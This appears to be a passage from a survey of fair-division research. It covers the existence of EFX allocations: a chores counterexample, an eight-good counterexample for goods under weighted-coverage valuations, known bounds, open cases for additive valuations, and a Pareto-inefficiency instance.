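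Agent 1's bundle must contain at least three b chores and three c chores to cost at least 20 to both kinds of agent. It therefore costs agent 1 at least 24, or 23 after removing a b chore. At most two c chores are left for the other three agents, so one of them has none. That agent's bundle contains one large chore and at most two b chores, so it costs agent 1 at most 22, which is less than 23 and violates EFX.

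Objective valuations, where agents agree about the sign of each item, do not guarantee an EFX allocation, because one may not exist when every item is a chore for everyone. For equitability, by contrast, an EQX allocation always exists when all items are chores. The paper leaves open whether EFX allocations always exist for three agents with additive costs, except in special cases such as when each agent has only two different costs.

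### EFX for goods

A counterexample is also known for goods, but only with non-additive valuations. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three agents and eight goods that has no EFX allocation. The agents have weighted-coverage valuations, a special kind of submodular valuation. Each good covers certain features, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the features it covers, so covering a feature twice adds nothing.

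There are two goods of each of three types, A, B and C, one type for each of the agents a, b and c, and two more goods, x and y. The construction has two stages:

1. Each agent judges a bundle by the best pair in it. Her favourite pair is a good of her own type with y, then one good of each of the other two types, then a good of her own type with x. Apart from relabelling, only one allocation is then EFX: a has A and y, b has B, x and both C goods, and c has A and B.
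2. The triple of B, C and x becomes worth more to a than any pair, and the corresponding triples become worth more to b and c. Removing one C from b's bundle now leaves exactly the triple that a prefers to her own pair, so the allocation is no longer EFX.

The change creates no new EFX allocation. Every valuable triple contains x, so at most one agent can hold such a triple. The other two agents must then hold particular pairs, and giving y to any agent violates EFX.

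Akrami and colleagues found the first version of this counterexample by computer search. They wrote the existence of an EFX allocation as a logical formula, gave it to an automated solver, and then looked for a symmetric instance that people could check by hand.

With three agents, the smallest counterexample to the existence of an EFX allocation has eight goods. With seven or fewer, an EFX allocation exists whenever adding a good never lowers a bundle's value. For n agents, counterexamples exist whenever there are at least n + 5 goods, while Ryoga Mahara proved that an EFX allocation exists if there are at most n + 3. Mahara also proved that an EFX allocation always exists if up to n − 2 goods can be left out, so three agents never need to leave out more than one.

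With additive valuations over goods, the existence question is still open for four or more agents. The latest list of solved cases, from Alkassar and colleagues on 30 November 2026, includes:

- three agents;
- any number of agents with at most three different valuations among them;
- any number of agents when every value is one of two numbers;
- four agents and at most nine goods.

A counterexample with four agents would therefore need four different valuations, at least ten goods and at least three different values. Akrami and colleagues note that four agents with additive valuations can always have an EFX allocation if they leave out one good. If all goods must go to someone, the best general guarantee is that each agent values her own bundle at no less than about 0.618 times any other agent's bundle with any one good removed. For up to seven agents, the factor is two-thirds.

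Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists the problem as unsolved and asks for a table of values for which no EFX allocation exists. It describes the result for chores as some evidence that such a table exists for goods.

Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, give an instance with four agents and eight goods in which every agent values every good positively but no EFX allocation is Pareto optimal. This rules out proving that EFX allocations always exist by building one while keeping it Pareto optimal at every step. Two of the goods are so valuable that EFX requires each of them to be an agent's entire bundle. In one EFX allocation the agents' values are 7, 7, 8 and 6. A trade raises the second agent's value to 8 and lowers nobody else's, but it puts a less valuable good in the same bundle as one of those two, so the allocation is no longer EFX.
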